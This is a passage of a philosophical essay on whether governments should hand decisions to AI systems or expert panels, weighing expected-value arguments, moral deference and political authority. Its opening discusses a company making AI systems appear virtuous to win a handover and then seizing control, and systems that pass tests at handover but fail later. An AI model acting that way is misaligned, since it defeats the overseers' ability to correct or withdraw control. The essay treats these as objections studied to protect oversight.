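Another reader worried about who would control the systems. Companies and governments can rewrite an AI system's values in a way they can't rewrite a person's, so whoever held that power would capture every institution that relied on the system. Bentham's Bulldog answered that systems under the sway of giant corporations presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and so wouldn't qualify. The reader replied that a company could make its systems virtuous to encourage the handover, then seize control afterwards. Bentham's Bulldog suggests in the essay that governments could require leading models from several companies to agree on a plan. The reader thought a conspiracy could manipulate all the models, since few companies would have to take part. This seems to me the more serious objection, because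 the systems could pass all six tests on the day of the handover and still fail later.

Others questioned the goal. One asked why AI systems aligned with human values would endorse a very different morality if human values turned out to be mistaken. Another reader doubted that there are any moral truths and thought a fair compromise among billions of people impossible, because nobody has adequate data on what they value. He complained that people constantly told him why he had voted for Brexit and were always wrong. He also cited the theory of the second best, an economic result showing that getting close to ideal conditions doesn't guarantee getting close to the ideal outcome, which is much the same problem Gaus's socialist had.

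When a reader doubted that AI systems can reason morally at all, Bentham's Bulldog replied that the claim is conditional: people should hand over control if they have guarantees that the systems are good enough. That is a reasonable defence of premise 1, but premise 2 still needs evidence. If the default is worth 1, success 10 and failure −10, a government should go ahead when the chance of failure is 30 percent and refuse when it is 60 percent. Nobody yet knows how to tell which of these chances the government faces.

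## When letting someone else decide has higher expected value

Someone who can't check a judge's answers may still prefer its decisions to her own because of what she believes about it. Philosophers have worked out exactly what she would have to believe if the judge forms probabilities. They started with an easy case, in which the judge is her later self.

### Trusting one's later self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle. For any claim A and any number x from 0 to 1,

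P(A | my later credence in A is x) = x

Suppose a legislator is unsure whether insects suffer. If she knows that next year she will be 90 percent sure they do, she should be 90 percent sure now. If she doesn't know what she will believe next year, her credence now should be the average of the credences she might have then, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if she is equally likely to end up 90 percent or 30 percent sure, she should be 60 percent sure now.

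Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument. Suppose the legislator thinks she has an even chance of becoming 90 percent confident that insects suffer, but given that she does, her confidence now that they suffer is only 50 percent. She sells a bookmaker, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if insects suffer, and they agree to cancel the sale if she doesn't reach 90 percent. If she does reach it, she will think 90 cents a fair price to buy the ticket back, and will lose 40 cents on the two trades. The bookmaker adds a side bet in which she wins 20 cents if she reaches 90 percent and loses 20 cents if she doesn't. She then loses 20 cents whatever happens, though each bet looked fair to her when she made it.

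It is not clear how much this proves. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that such a loss can reveal mere self-doubt, a less serious fault than incoherence. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) goes further and denies that breaking the principle exposes anyone to a guaranteed loss. Van Fraassen, who invented the principle, also stopped relying on bets. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he defends a weaker requirement, that a person's opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have. His example is a forecaster who announces at 6 p.m. that the chance of rain is 50 percent, although his methods are certain to bring the figure below 20 percent by 8 the next morning. Those methods are faulty whether or not anybody bets against him.

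The original principle gives bad advice when the later self is a poor judge. Briggs collects examples from several philosophers:

- **Drugs:** you are about to take a drug that will make you 99 percent sure that you can fly by flapping your arms. You shouldn't believe now that you can fly.
- **Memory loss:** you are eating spaghetti, but you will forget this and remember only that you have spaghetti at one dinner in ten. Your credence that you ate it tonight will fall to 10 percent, and yet it should be close to 1 while the plate is in front of you.
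- **Manipulation:** your friend Persi, a very eloquent magician, can convince you that he knows how a coin landed. You know now that he might not.
- **Changed standards:** if you enrol at a certain university, its professors will make you 90 percent sure that God exists, because they think people may choose what to believe. Enrolling is not evidence that God exists.

The university example is the closest to ethics. The student comes to accept different standards for what counts as a good reason without forgetting anything or being drugged, and by her present standards the new ones are worse.

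Briggs responds by restricting the principle to people who are certain that they will receive true evidence and conditionalise on it. Someone conditionalises if, on learning E, she adopts the credence she already had on the supposition that E is true. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, likewise takes the principle to be about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. The restricted principle is easy to accept but harder to use, because someone who expects her moral views to change has to know that the change will be an improvement before she can treat her later views as a guide.

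### Free information

A related result concerns information rather than judges. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person will always gather relevant information before a decision if it costs her nothing. (Frank Ramsey had the idea in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.)

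Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. Suppose the US government wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax system on the whole country or choose the best system for each state. Choosing state by state can't produce a lower total, because every state gets a system at least as good for it as the national one. Similarly, someone who will learn something before she acts can choose the best act for each thing she might learn. In symbols, let Cr(h & p) be her credence that h is true and that she will learn p, and let a(h) be the value of act a if h is true. Then

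Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h & p) a(h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h) a(h)

On the left she picks an act separately for each p, and on the right she picks one act for all of them. The two sides are equal if she would do the same thing whatever she learned.

The proof relies on easily overlooked assumptions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. First, looking must not change the facts that matter. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Second, the person must be certain that she will conditionalise on what she learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. This prisoner is better off without the experiment. Third, the person must be certain that she will then choose the best act by her new beliefs, unlike a compulsive loser,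 who always picks the worst one. The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, on which an act can be worth doing partly because it is a sign of something good that it does not cause.

Ahmed and Salow argue that another hidden assumption is that people can tell exactly what they have learned. For example, an unmarked clock might have one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. If you glance at it, you learn the hand's position only to within one place on either side. When the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is even, when it is odd. You are misled in the same way about whether the number is odd or even wherever the hand is. Suppose somebody offers you two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. If you look,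 you will always buy the losing ticket. Since you know this in advance, you should refuse to look. Ahmed and Salow admit that philosophers dispute this description of what you learn. But people who think hard about a moral question often can't say precisely what their considerations support, so we shouldn't assume that ethics is free of this problem.

Skyrms also shows that Good's theorem holds when a person is going to think about a subject rather than run an experiment, provided that her present credences satisfy a suitable version of the reflection principle. So moral reflection can be worth as much to her as a laboratory result, if she trusts it in the way the principle describes.

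### Accurate judges and costly mistakes

Good's theorem supports listening to a good judge, but not necessarily letting the judge decide. Suppose a legislature thinks some practice is 60 percent likely to be permissible. Wrongly allowing the practice loses 10 units of value, and wrongly banning it loses 1. A judge gets such questions right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the practice is permissible, and will act on its verdict.

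If the legislature lets the judge decide, the judge wrongly allows the practice with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, for an expected loss of 0.8, and wrongly bans it with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, for an expected loss of 0.12. The total expected loss is 0.92. A standing ban is wrong only if the practice is permissible, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. The ban has the lower expected loss even though it is right half as often as the judge.

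| Who decides | Chance of the right decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | 60% | 4.00 |
| Standing ban | 40% | 0.60 |
| Judge | 80% | 0.92 |
| Cautious judge | about 70% | 0.34 |

The cautious judge in the last row recognises 99 percent of impermissible practices but only half of permissible ones. It makes more mistakes than the first judge but does far better than both that judge and the ban, because nearly all its mistakes lose little value.

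Greater accuracy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to justify control. As with Hare's seat belts, it would be sufficient if all mistakes were equally bad. If each mistake counted as a loss of 1, the first judge's expected loss would be 0.2, the permission's 0.4 and the ban's 0.6. With the original losses, a judge who is right with probability a, whichever way the truth lies, has an expected loss of 4.6(1 − a), which is lower than the ban's only if a is above about 0.87.

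Asking the judge for advice would not increase the legislature's expected loss, as Good's theorem implies, but it would not help here either. If the judge calls the practice permissible, the legislature's credence that it is permissible should rise from 0.6 to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. Allowing the practice would then have an expected loss of 1.43, and banning it 0.86, so the legislature should keep the ban. It should also keep the ban if the judge calls the practice impermissible. Letting the same judge decide, however, would add 0.32 to the expected loss.

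The judge does badly because it acts on its verdict without considering how bad each possible mistake would be. A judge that weighed those mistakes as the legislature does would allow the practice only if it were more than 10/11 (about 91 percent) sure that the practice was permissible. If it also shared the legislature's starting point, it would never be that sure, so it would always choose the ban.

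### Trusting an expert with every decision

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) studies this more careful kind of expert, who supplies probabilities and then chooses whatever is best by those probabilities and by the values of the person consulting them. It proposes that you defer to an expert when, for every decision, you would rather let the expert make it than make it yourself, a condition it calls Value. Formally, let S be the strategy of taking whatever option maximises expected utility according to the expert. Value holds when E(S) ≥ E(O) for every set of options and every option O in it, where E is the expectation by your current probabilities.

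They prove that Value is equivalent to a condition on beliefs, Total Trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

X can be anything with a numerical value, such as how much better one bill is than another. If you learn that the expert expects the first bill to be better by at least 5 units, you should also expect it to be better by at least 5.

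Total Trust is useful because it is weaker than reflection, and good experts are often unsure how good they are. Suppose you give even odds on whether insects feel pain. If they do, a panel of biologists will be 90 percent confident that they do, and if they don't, it will be 80 percent confident that they don't. The panel itself is unsure which of these two opinions is the expert opinion. If you learn that the panel's credence in insect pain is 0.9, you should become certain that insects feel pain, because the panel has that credence only if they do. Reflection would instead require a credence of 0.9. You should still let the panel decide anything that depends on insect pain, because its credence is closer to the truth than yours whether or not insects feel pain.

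You can trust a panel even if you know it is overconfident. Suppose there are four equally likely situations. In one, the panel is certain that insects feel pain, and in another it is certain that they don't. It is right both times. In the other two, it gives a 60 percent probability that insects feel pain, but they do in only one. So when the panel says 60 percent, you should think 50. Dorst and colleagues show that you would still do at least as well, in expectation, by letting this panel make every decision that depends only on whether insects feel pain as by deciding yourself, because the cases in which it is certain make up for the others.

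Their results also help explain why the usual talk of accuracy is too loose. You satisfy Total Trust exactly when you expect the expert's estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy, given a generous view of which measures are reasonable. If you expect less than this, deferring can be a mistake. In one of their examples, a person assigns probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 percent to three possibilities. She expects a certain expert to be at least as accurate as she is about every yes-or-no proposition, on all the standard measures. The decision is whether to take a gamble that pays 29 in the first case, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert will take it whatever the expert's opinion turns out to be, and the person expects to lose 0.26 as a result, so she should keep the decision herself.

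Total Trust is demanding because it covers every subject. People trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. The same definitions work when restricted to a single question, but Dorst and colleagues only conjecture that totally trusting an expert about a question is enough to justify handing over every decision that depends on it. A legislature might well trust biologists in this way about insect nerves, but that wouldn't settle whether it should trust anyone in this way about how much insect pain matters.

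### When the values are in doubt

These theorems all take the decision maker's utilities as given. The expert has better information about which option will serve the decision maker's ends, but doesn't influence what those ends are. A panel with the power to license insect farms, however, would ordinarily rely on its own view of how bad it is to kill an insect. A legislature that rejects that view could trust every probability the panel announces and still have good reason to keep control of licensing.

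A moral realist can treat values as facts that people are uncertain about, much as MacAskill and Ord do. The possibilities then include moral theories as well as facts about nerves. An option's utility in each possibility is how good it really is if that possibility is true, and the panel assigns probabilities to all the possibilities. The theorems apply unchanged, provided there is a common scale for the moral theories.

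Yet the numbers in the calculation are now moral claims themselves. The ban came out ahead of the judge who was right 80 percent of the time on the assumption that wrongly allowing the practice has a cost of 10. If the cost is c instead, the judge's expected loss is 0.12 + 0.08c, and the judge beats the ban when c is less than 6. Suppose the legislators give equal credence to a cost of 10 and a cost of 1, and that this doubt has nothing to do with the judge's reliability or with whether the practice is permissible. The average cost is then 5.5 and the judge's expected loss is 0.56, slightly below the ban's 0.6. If the legislators asked the judge for the value of c, its answer would determine how reliable it had to be for them to defer to it.

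Many people don't have a number for c, or even a probability for each candidate. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. So someone whose values are unsettled can't assume that free advice is worth having.

An anti-realist, who thinks there are no moral facts, can limit delegation to factual questions and insist that the panel apply her values. The theorems still apply, but delegating this way helps only if she knows what her values imply. She can also be uncertain about what she would value after thinking about it for longer, which is a fact about her that another person could conceivably know better than she does.

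The anti-realist still needs a reason to care about what she would value later. Van Fraassen describes a boy, Pierino, who thinks one block is worth three marbles and knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. Today he is willing to trade three marbles for one block, and next year he will be willing to trade nine blocks to get them back. If he makes both trades, he will end up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. Van Fraassen concludes that a person who wants to avoid guaranteed losses of this kind must keep her present valuations within the range of those she may come to have.

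Not every foreseen change in values deserves respect. A legislator who expects to stop caring about insects because farming companies will advertise heavily has no reason to stop caring today. She should instead avoid the trades or the advertisements. If she expects to stop caring after thinking through the arguments, she has some reason to be less concerned now, at least if she considers careful thought a better guide to her values than her present feelings. An anti-realist can make that distinction, but it rests on her own standards for changing her mind, and another anti-realist may have different standards.

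### Delegating a question nobody has solved

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses a definition of this kind in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. U(w) is how good he would judge a possible world w to be "after an idealized process of reflection". He doesn't know what U is, but he would like a powerful AI system to choose the action with the highest expected U.

Philosophers disagree about what it should mean for an action to "lead to" an outcome. Skyrms gives the standard example, Newcomb's problem. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding 1,000 dollars. The opaque box holds a million dollars if a fairly reliable test predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Taking only the opaque box is good evidence that the million is there, but it can't cause the million to be there,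 because the money is already in place. Someone who computes the expected value of each action must first decide whether to count such evidence.

Christiano proposes delegating the choice of decision theory too. Let U′(a) be how good he would judge the *action* a to be after ideal reflection. An AI system that maximises the expected value of U′ doesn't need him to choose a decision theory first, because his reflection would include working out which one is right. Until the system knows what he would conclude, it should act sensibly given its uncertainty about U′.

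One objection is that judging an action means understanding its consequences, so the imagined reflection would have to be very powerful. Christiano replies that it need only be as wise as the AI system. If he would approve of an action because of an effect the system can't anticipate, that effect won't change what the system chooses. He is less sure about how an advanced system would work inside. It may not score every possible action and pick the best, and it may need to think about how to think. Perhaps maximising expected U is a useful principle for organising such a system, and maximising expected U′ is not a satisfactory substitute. He considers this possibility the best reason to study decision theory now, but he isn't convinced that people need to do that work themselves rather than leave it to AI.

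A legislature could treat the ethics of insect farming in the same way. It could instruct a panel to estimate how good the legislators would judge each bill to be if they had reflected properly, without first settling how much an insect's pain matters. If X is that judgment, Total Trust makes sense even if no moral facts exist. The legislators only have to expect X to be high when the panel's estimate of it is high, which they can do without knowing what X is.

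It is less obvious what could justify that expectation. The legislators can compare the panel's past estimates with their own conclusions only on questions they have finished reflecting on, which are probably the easy ones. They still have to say what counts as proper reflection. The proposal lets them avoid answering the moral question themselves, which is a gain, but they still need grounds for trusting whoever does answer it.

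### The right to take control back

If trust is this hard to establish in advance, an obvious precaution is to make the handover reversible, so that somebody can later take back control.

The insect panel from earlier has a 70 percent chance of being good, which would make it worth 10 over its whole term, and a 30 percent chance of being bad, which would make it worth −10. If nobody can dismiss it, its expected value is 4, compared with 1 for the default.

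Now suppose that after a tenth of the term, the legislators find out which kind of panel they have and may return to the default. They keep a good panel and drop a bad one. A bad panel gives them −1 before they drop it, and the default gives them 0.9 over the rest of the term, for a total of −0.1. The expected value of the reversible handover is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−0.1) = 6.97, so the right to withdraw adds 2.97. Good's theorem applies again because the legislators can make their later choice depend on what they learn.

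In reality legislators would sometimes misjudge the panel:

| Arrangement | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Default | 1.00 |
| Irreversible handover | 4.00 |
| Reversible, legislators always judge the panel correctly | 6.97 |
| Reversible, legislators judge it correctly 80% of the time | 5.24 |
| Reversible, legislators dismiss 70% of good panels and 20% of bad ones | 0.63 |

The last row describes a plausible case. If legislators dismiss panels for being unpopular, they may dismiss a good panel for its unwelcome conclusions about cheap protein and keep a bad one that tells people what they want to hear. The right to withdraw then makes the handover worse than the default. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because these legislators don't respond properly to what they learn.

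Foreseeing this, they might prefer to bind themselves, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. But with these payoffs, binding themselves makes sense only if they initially think the panel's chance of being bad is below 45 percent, the same limit as for the handover to AI systems.

Keeping the right to withdraw also has ongoing drawbacks. The legislature has to keep its own experts, or it won't be able to tell a good panel from a bad one. Other parties may refuse to make long agreements with a panel that could lose its power next year. And a panel that fears dismissal may avoid any policy whose harms come before its benefits. If the legislators always judge correctly and the panel's chance of being bad is q, the right is worth 9.9q before subtracting these drawbacks. If the drawbacks reduce expected value by 1, the right is worth keeping when q is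 above about 10 percent, but not at 5 percent, when it is worth only about 0.5.

If a bad panel could do all its damage during the trial, withdrawing afterwards would gain only the 0.9 from going back to the default, and the right to withdraw would be worth 0.27 instead of 2.97. A trial on small decisions avoids this, as long as the panel behaves the same way when the decisions are large. The right is also worth nothing if a bad panel can abolish it, so the power to dismiss the panel has to belong to somebody the panel doesn't control.

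## Objections to deferring on moral questions

So far, the case for deferring to a judge has depended on how often the judge is right and how bad its mistakes are. But many philosophers think there is something wrong with taking another person's word on a moral question, even when you know that the person is reliable.

The standard example used in these objections comes from the philosopher Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises some moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Nobody would mind if Eleanor had asked whether animals can suffer, but many people feel that she should have settled the moral question herself.

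### Asking for reasons

In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, Hills (2015) contrasts two claims about sales tax. If someone claims that raising it by 1 percent will bring in a certain number of millions, you can check that she knows about tax and then believe her. If she claims that raising it is morally wrong, Hills thinks you should ask why and decide for yourself whether to accept her explanation.

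Hills does not think the main objection to deferring on moral questions is that advisers are unreliable. Many are, but other people's moral judgments are unlikely to be much worse in general than one's own, so doubts about reliability would also count against making up one's own mind.

Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. Eleanor has learned that she shouldn't eat meat, but she doesn't know what to think about eating eggs. If eating meat is wrong, someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons for the conclusion, and she can do both in similar but not identical cases. For Hills, these six abilities make up moral understanding, and people develop them by practice, much as they learn to swim.

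Hills also thinks that understanding affects how much credit an action deserves. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of self-interest. His action has no moral worth, because he doesn't do it for the reasons that make it right. Hills thinks the same is true of a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to, even if his motives are better.

Hills accepts that not everyone should try to live up to this ideal. A temperate person would drink one glass of wine and stop, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to do the same. Similarly, people with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. So deferring is usually less than ideal, but sometimes acceptable. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) also defends deferring, arguing that even if knowing that something is wrong is worse than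 understanding why, people wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring a reliable adviser.

Hills's objection is much more convincing when applied to Eleanor than to a legislature. People care about Eleanor's character, and she has years to improve it. When a legislature decides whether to permit insect farms, the moral worth of its members' votes seems trivial compared with what might happen to the insects. Moral understanding is still of practical use to legislators, because those who never practise moral reasoning will find it hard to notice when their advisers have gone wrong.

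### Finding a moral expert

Even if deferring to a moral expert is acceptable, it may be impossible to identify one. People can check a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath argues that ethics has no similar check. To find out how often someone answers controversial moral questions correctly, you have to work out the answers through your own moral reasoning. You could test a friend on easy questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, but almost everyone would pass. On harder questions, you would already need to know the answers to tell whether your friend's were right.

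McGrath thinks the apparent oddness of moral deference is a puzzle for moral realists. If there are deep and unobvious moral facts, one would expect some people to be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no odder than deferring to a geographer.

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) replies that McGrath's test wouldn't identify experts in any field. Under this test, a patient deciding which headache pill to take would first have to check whether her doctor was right about the causes of allergies. But if people could simply look up who was right about a controversial question, it wouldn't be controversial. The lack of an independent check also gives Eleanor no reason to prefer her own judgment, because she can't check that independently either. The same problem arises outside ethics, since nobody can test other people's eyesight without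 relying on some of her own senses.

In Sliwa's view, Eleanor needs only good reason to think her friend is reliable about this question. The friend might have judged well before, thought hard about the subject, or come recommended by someone Eleanor trusts. This is a good answer to McGrath, but the comparison with eyesight is too generous, because people who have thought about the same moral problem often disagree about it, while people looking at the same table rarely disagree about where it is.

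Another approach is to judge potential experts by how they prepare. *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* (Lohmar 2021) starts with a person facing an important moral decision who gathers facts, considers similar cases, looks for her own biases and talks to people she respects. This preparation would be pointless if she didn't expect it to make her later self more likely to answer correctly, and she can expect that without knowing what the answer will be.

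Lohmar then imagines an ordinary person who wonders how much she ought to give to charity and already knows as much about charities as any moral philosopher. She gets several good hours a week to think about the question. When she starts to run out of ideas, she gains access to what other people have written and the skill to assess it. Finally, she presents her views to others with the same advantages, who criticise her mistakes. If each step makes her more reliable, she ends up more reliable than she was and very much like a moral philosopher. Lohmar concludes that moral philosophers are generally more reliable about ethics than the average person.

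Philosophers could have biases of their own that cancel these advantages, but Lohmar thinks they are unlikely to be strong enough. Someone can also be more reliable than the average person and still be unreliable. If most people did much worse than chance on yes-or-no moral questions, an "expert" could do better than them and still do worse than a coin flip. Lohmar replies that people probably do somewhat better than chance. That seems plausible for familiar questions, but less obviously so for questions where common opinion has had little testing, such as those about insects or population ethics.

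People who have been through all of Lohmar's steps still disagree, including about meat. Sliwa thinks this explains what is wrong with Eleanor's case. Eleanor could easily have asked an equally thoughtful friend who believes that eating meat is fine, and would then have reached the opposite view. She is like someone who has bought a painting that might be a Monet. If distinguished experts disagree about the painting, the buyer can't settle the matter by believing whichever one she happens to ask. Sliwa concludes that testimony is not a reliable source of belief on controversial questions, moral or not.

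Sliwa's principle allows ordinary moral advice, but it excludes questions like insect farming, which are the ones people want an authority for. They hardly need one to tell them that slavery is wrong. The principle is also too strict when somebody has to decide. Suppose 70 percent of careful thinkers reach the right answer to some question, while Eleanor has a 55 percent chance of getting it right on her own. Deferring to a randomly chosen careful thinker won't give her knowledge, but it will improve her odds. The main difficulty is that nobody can be sure the figure is 70 percent rather than 40.

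### The duty to reduce the risk of wrongdoing

Suppose Eleanor does have good reason to think her friend is more reliable than she is. Enoch (2014) argues in *A defense of moral deference* that she may then be obliged to defer. People have a moral duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal. If deferring to an expert reduces that risk, it is permissible, and sometimes admirable and even required.

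A nurse might have to decide whether to tell a family something that a patient said in confidence. She knows that she chooses rightly in such cases 70 percent of the time and that an experienced colleague does so 90 percent of the time. If she relies on her own judgment instead of deferring to the colleague, she triples the risk of wronging somebody, from 10 percent to 30. It would be strange for her to justify that added risk to the family by saying that she wanted to exercise her moral understanding.

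Enoch admits that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, and explains it by the emotions that usually go with moral judgments. A compassionate person is upset by an animal's pain, not by the abstract fact that an act is wrong. Eleanor has learned only the abstract fact, so the usual feelings may be missing. This explanation fits the case well and is compatible with thinking that she should defer. Howell reaches a similar compromise in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*. It might always be better to gain moral knowledge without deferring, but the risk of acting impermissibly might almost always outweigh that advantage.

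Sliwa supports this conclusion with more ordinary cases. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and her parents have offered what they can afford. They wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier parents for more. They may know that his parents would be happy to pay, but they also know that they want the answer to be yes. So they ask a friend, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. Thinking further about the friend's answer could even be a mistake, because it would give them time to talk themselves out of it. Other people may also be better at noticing some things. Someone with many siblings may have had more practice at recognising unfairness, as an experienced doctor has had more practice at reading X-rays.

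Both defences hold only if other things are equal, and often they are not, because some wrongs are much worse than others. This is why, in the previous section, a standing ban could do better than an accurate judge.

More importantly, these are defences of taking someone's word, which is different from giving them control. Sliwa herself is troubled by the case of Maria, who has so little confidence that she leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. Sliwa thinks Maria has given up her agency, and that it would be just as bad if he chose her clothes and meals.

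### When one person has authority over another

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify handing over decisions in this way, which *The Problem of Authority* describes as "subjecting one's will to that of another". *The Service Conception* sets out his two conditions. The first, the normal justification thesis, is that a person would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her if she tried to follow the authority's commands than if she didn't. The second, the independence condition, is that complying with those reasons is more important in the matter at hand than deciding for herself.

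Raz also thinks that an authority's commands replace the reasons on which they depend. In a passage that Himma quotes in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do*, Raz insists that such a command is not just one more reason to weigh against the others. This follows from the thesis, because a sailor who does better by obeying the navigator than by steering for himself loses that benefit if he recalculates the course every time and obeys only when he agrees.

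The normal justification thesis applies a beats-the-default test to persons, where the default is deciding for oneself. It requires that a person would comply better with her reasons by following the authority than by using her own judgment. Her reasons are not the same as her wishes. If insects' suffering matters, a farmer has a reason not to cause it even if he doesn't care about insects.

Like other tests of this kind, the thesis doesn't settle which of two rival authorities a person should obey when both would do better than the default. It can also give different results for different people. A government's rules about medicines might have authority over most patients but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than the officials who wrote them.

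The independence condition covers cases in which F is greater than D but people should decide for themselves anyway. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women would choose for themselves, but it wouldn't follow that women should have to marry her choices. Eleanor's diet is partly like this. It seems more important that she choose between lentils and beans herself than that she choose well. But if eating beef wrongs cows, it is hard to see why deciding for herself should matter more than not wronging them. So calling a decision personal doesn't settle whether the condition covers it, because personal decisions can wrong others.

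### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) denies that knowing best is enough to give someone authority, by which he means the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions through commands. He calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that people may rule because they know what should be done. It makes sense to trust a medical expert, but a doctor's right to operate on a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

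Estlund asks readers to suppose that some religion is true and that it isn't theirs. If knowing best gave people authority, the believers in that religion would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely and reasonably doubted it. He finds this implausible and proposes instead that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Many mistaken views qualify, but crazy or vicious ones, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, don't.

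Estlund accepts that some people know more about political questions than others, so his objection holds even if Lohmar is right about moral philosophers. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he adds a reason why qualified people could doubt any list of experts. Educated people may differ from others in race, class or religion in ways that distort their moral views. Researchers can control for the factors they know about, but there may be others that nobody has noticed.

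Raz and Estlund disagree most clearly about people who are mistaken. Raz's test is whether a farmer would in fact comply better with his reasons by obeying the panel, and a farmer who fails to realise that he would is still bound. For Estlund, the farmer's doubt can prevent the panel from having authority over him if it is a qualified doubt. Estlund's religious example gives his view some support, since few people would want to be ruled by a true religion's priests if they had no way of recognising the religion as true. But his view depends heavily on which doubts qualify, and he leaves the details open.

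Suppose a minister with sole power to license insect farms permanently transfers that power to a panel because she has excellent evidence that the panel will judge better than she would. The panel passes Raz's test for her, and she has consented, as a patient does. But the farmers haven't consented, and neither have the people who think that killing billions of insects is monstrous. Her authority over them came with her office, and permission to use a power doesn't generally include permission to give it away. If she kept the power and followed the panel's advice on every licence, the same farms would open, but voters could still hold her responsible and replace her. Someone who single-handedly gave AI systems control over everyone's future would face the same objection on a much larger scale. Bentham's Bulldog favours a legal right to take control back, but this would only partly meet the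 objection.

### A council of sages

Suppose a government gives a council of nine sages the final say over criminal law. Out of every hundred criminal statutes parliament passes, ten punish people who have done nothing seriously wrong. The council would reduce this to four.

Hills's ideal gives only a weak objection here, because citizens already obey many laws they haven't thought about, and they could still discuss the council's reasons if it published them. McGrath's problem is more serious, since somebody has to choose the sages. Almost any sensible person would forbid murder and theft, so the council would be useful mainly on controversial matters such as assisted dying and drugs, where Sliwa thinks nobody can tell which expert to believe. It is also hard to imagine how parliament could learn the figure of four bad statutes in a hundred.

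If parliament did learn it, Enoch's argument would apply strongly. Legislators who ignored the council would knowingly take an avoidable risk of imprisoning people unjustly, so they would have a strong reason to follow its advice. They would have a reason to give the council the final say only if they expected to reject good advice in the future, as they might before an election.

Raz's normal justification thesis also seems to favour the council, at least for citizens who are less wise than the sages. The independence condition blocks this conclusion if self-government matters more than getting the law right when a country makes its criminal law. Six unjust statutes in every hundred is a lot to accept for the sake of self-government, especially for the people imprisoned under them. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis is an inadequate test for political authorities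 in any case.

Estlund would reject the council even if it were as wise as claimed, because qualified people could doubt its wisdom. He does think good results matter. He argues that if only fairness mattered, a country could replace its elections with coin tosses, since these give everyone the same zero chance of influencing the result. But he conjectures that no division of citizens into those who know and those who don't could be acceptable to all qualified points of view.

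The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that this holds democracy to too low a standard. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he argues that people have a right that anyone with political power over them be competent and use it competently. He grants that restricting the vote to competent citizens seems to fail Estlund's test, but considers it less unjust than letting everyone vote. In a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he denies committing the expert/boss fallacy, because he argues that incompetence disqualifies people from power, not that expertise entitles them to it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats parliament as a default that needs no defence, but it doesn't show that these nine sages should rule, because many other people would be competent too.

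Estlund sees a difference between a council and a parliament. In a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote, he concedes that a democratic majority rules over the minority, but he thinks that rule by experts adds an invidious comparison between citizens. Landa and Pevnick reject the choice between democracy and rule by the better informed, arguing that a well-functioning representative democracy already puts better-informed people in charge, by means that avoid Estlund's objections.

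*Authority and Expertise* raises a doubt about the council that applies even if the sages are wise and we reject Estlund's acceptability test. On this view, experts have authority because following them makes up for a person's own unreliability, so their authority fails if following them brings back much the same problem. If parliament writes bad criminal laws because frightened voters demand harsh punishments, the same voters will demand harsh sages. An outside body might choose better ones, but then parliament would need some reason to trust that body. Parliament would also have to explain to a citizen in prison why people nobody elected, and nobody can now remove, had the right to put him there.

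## Asking what people would judge after ideal reflection

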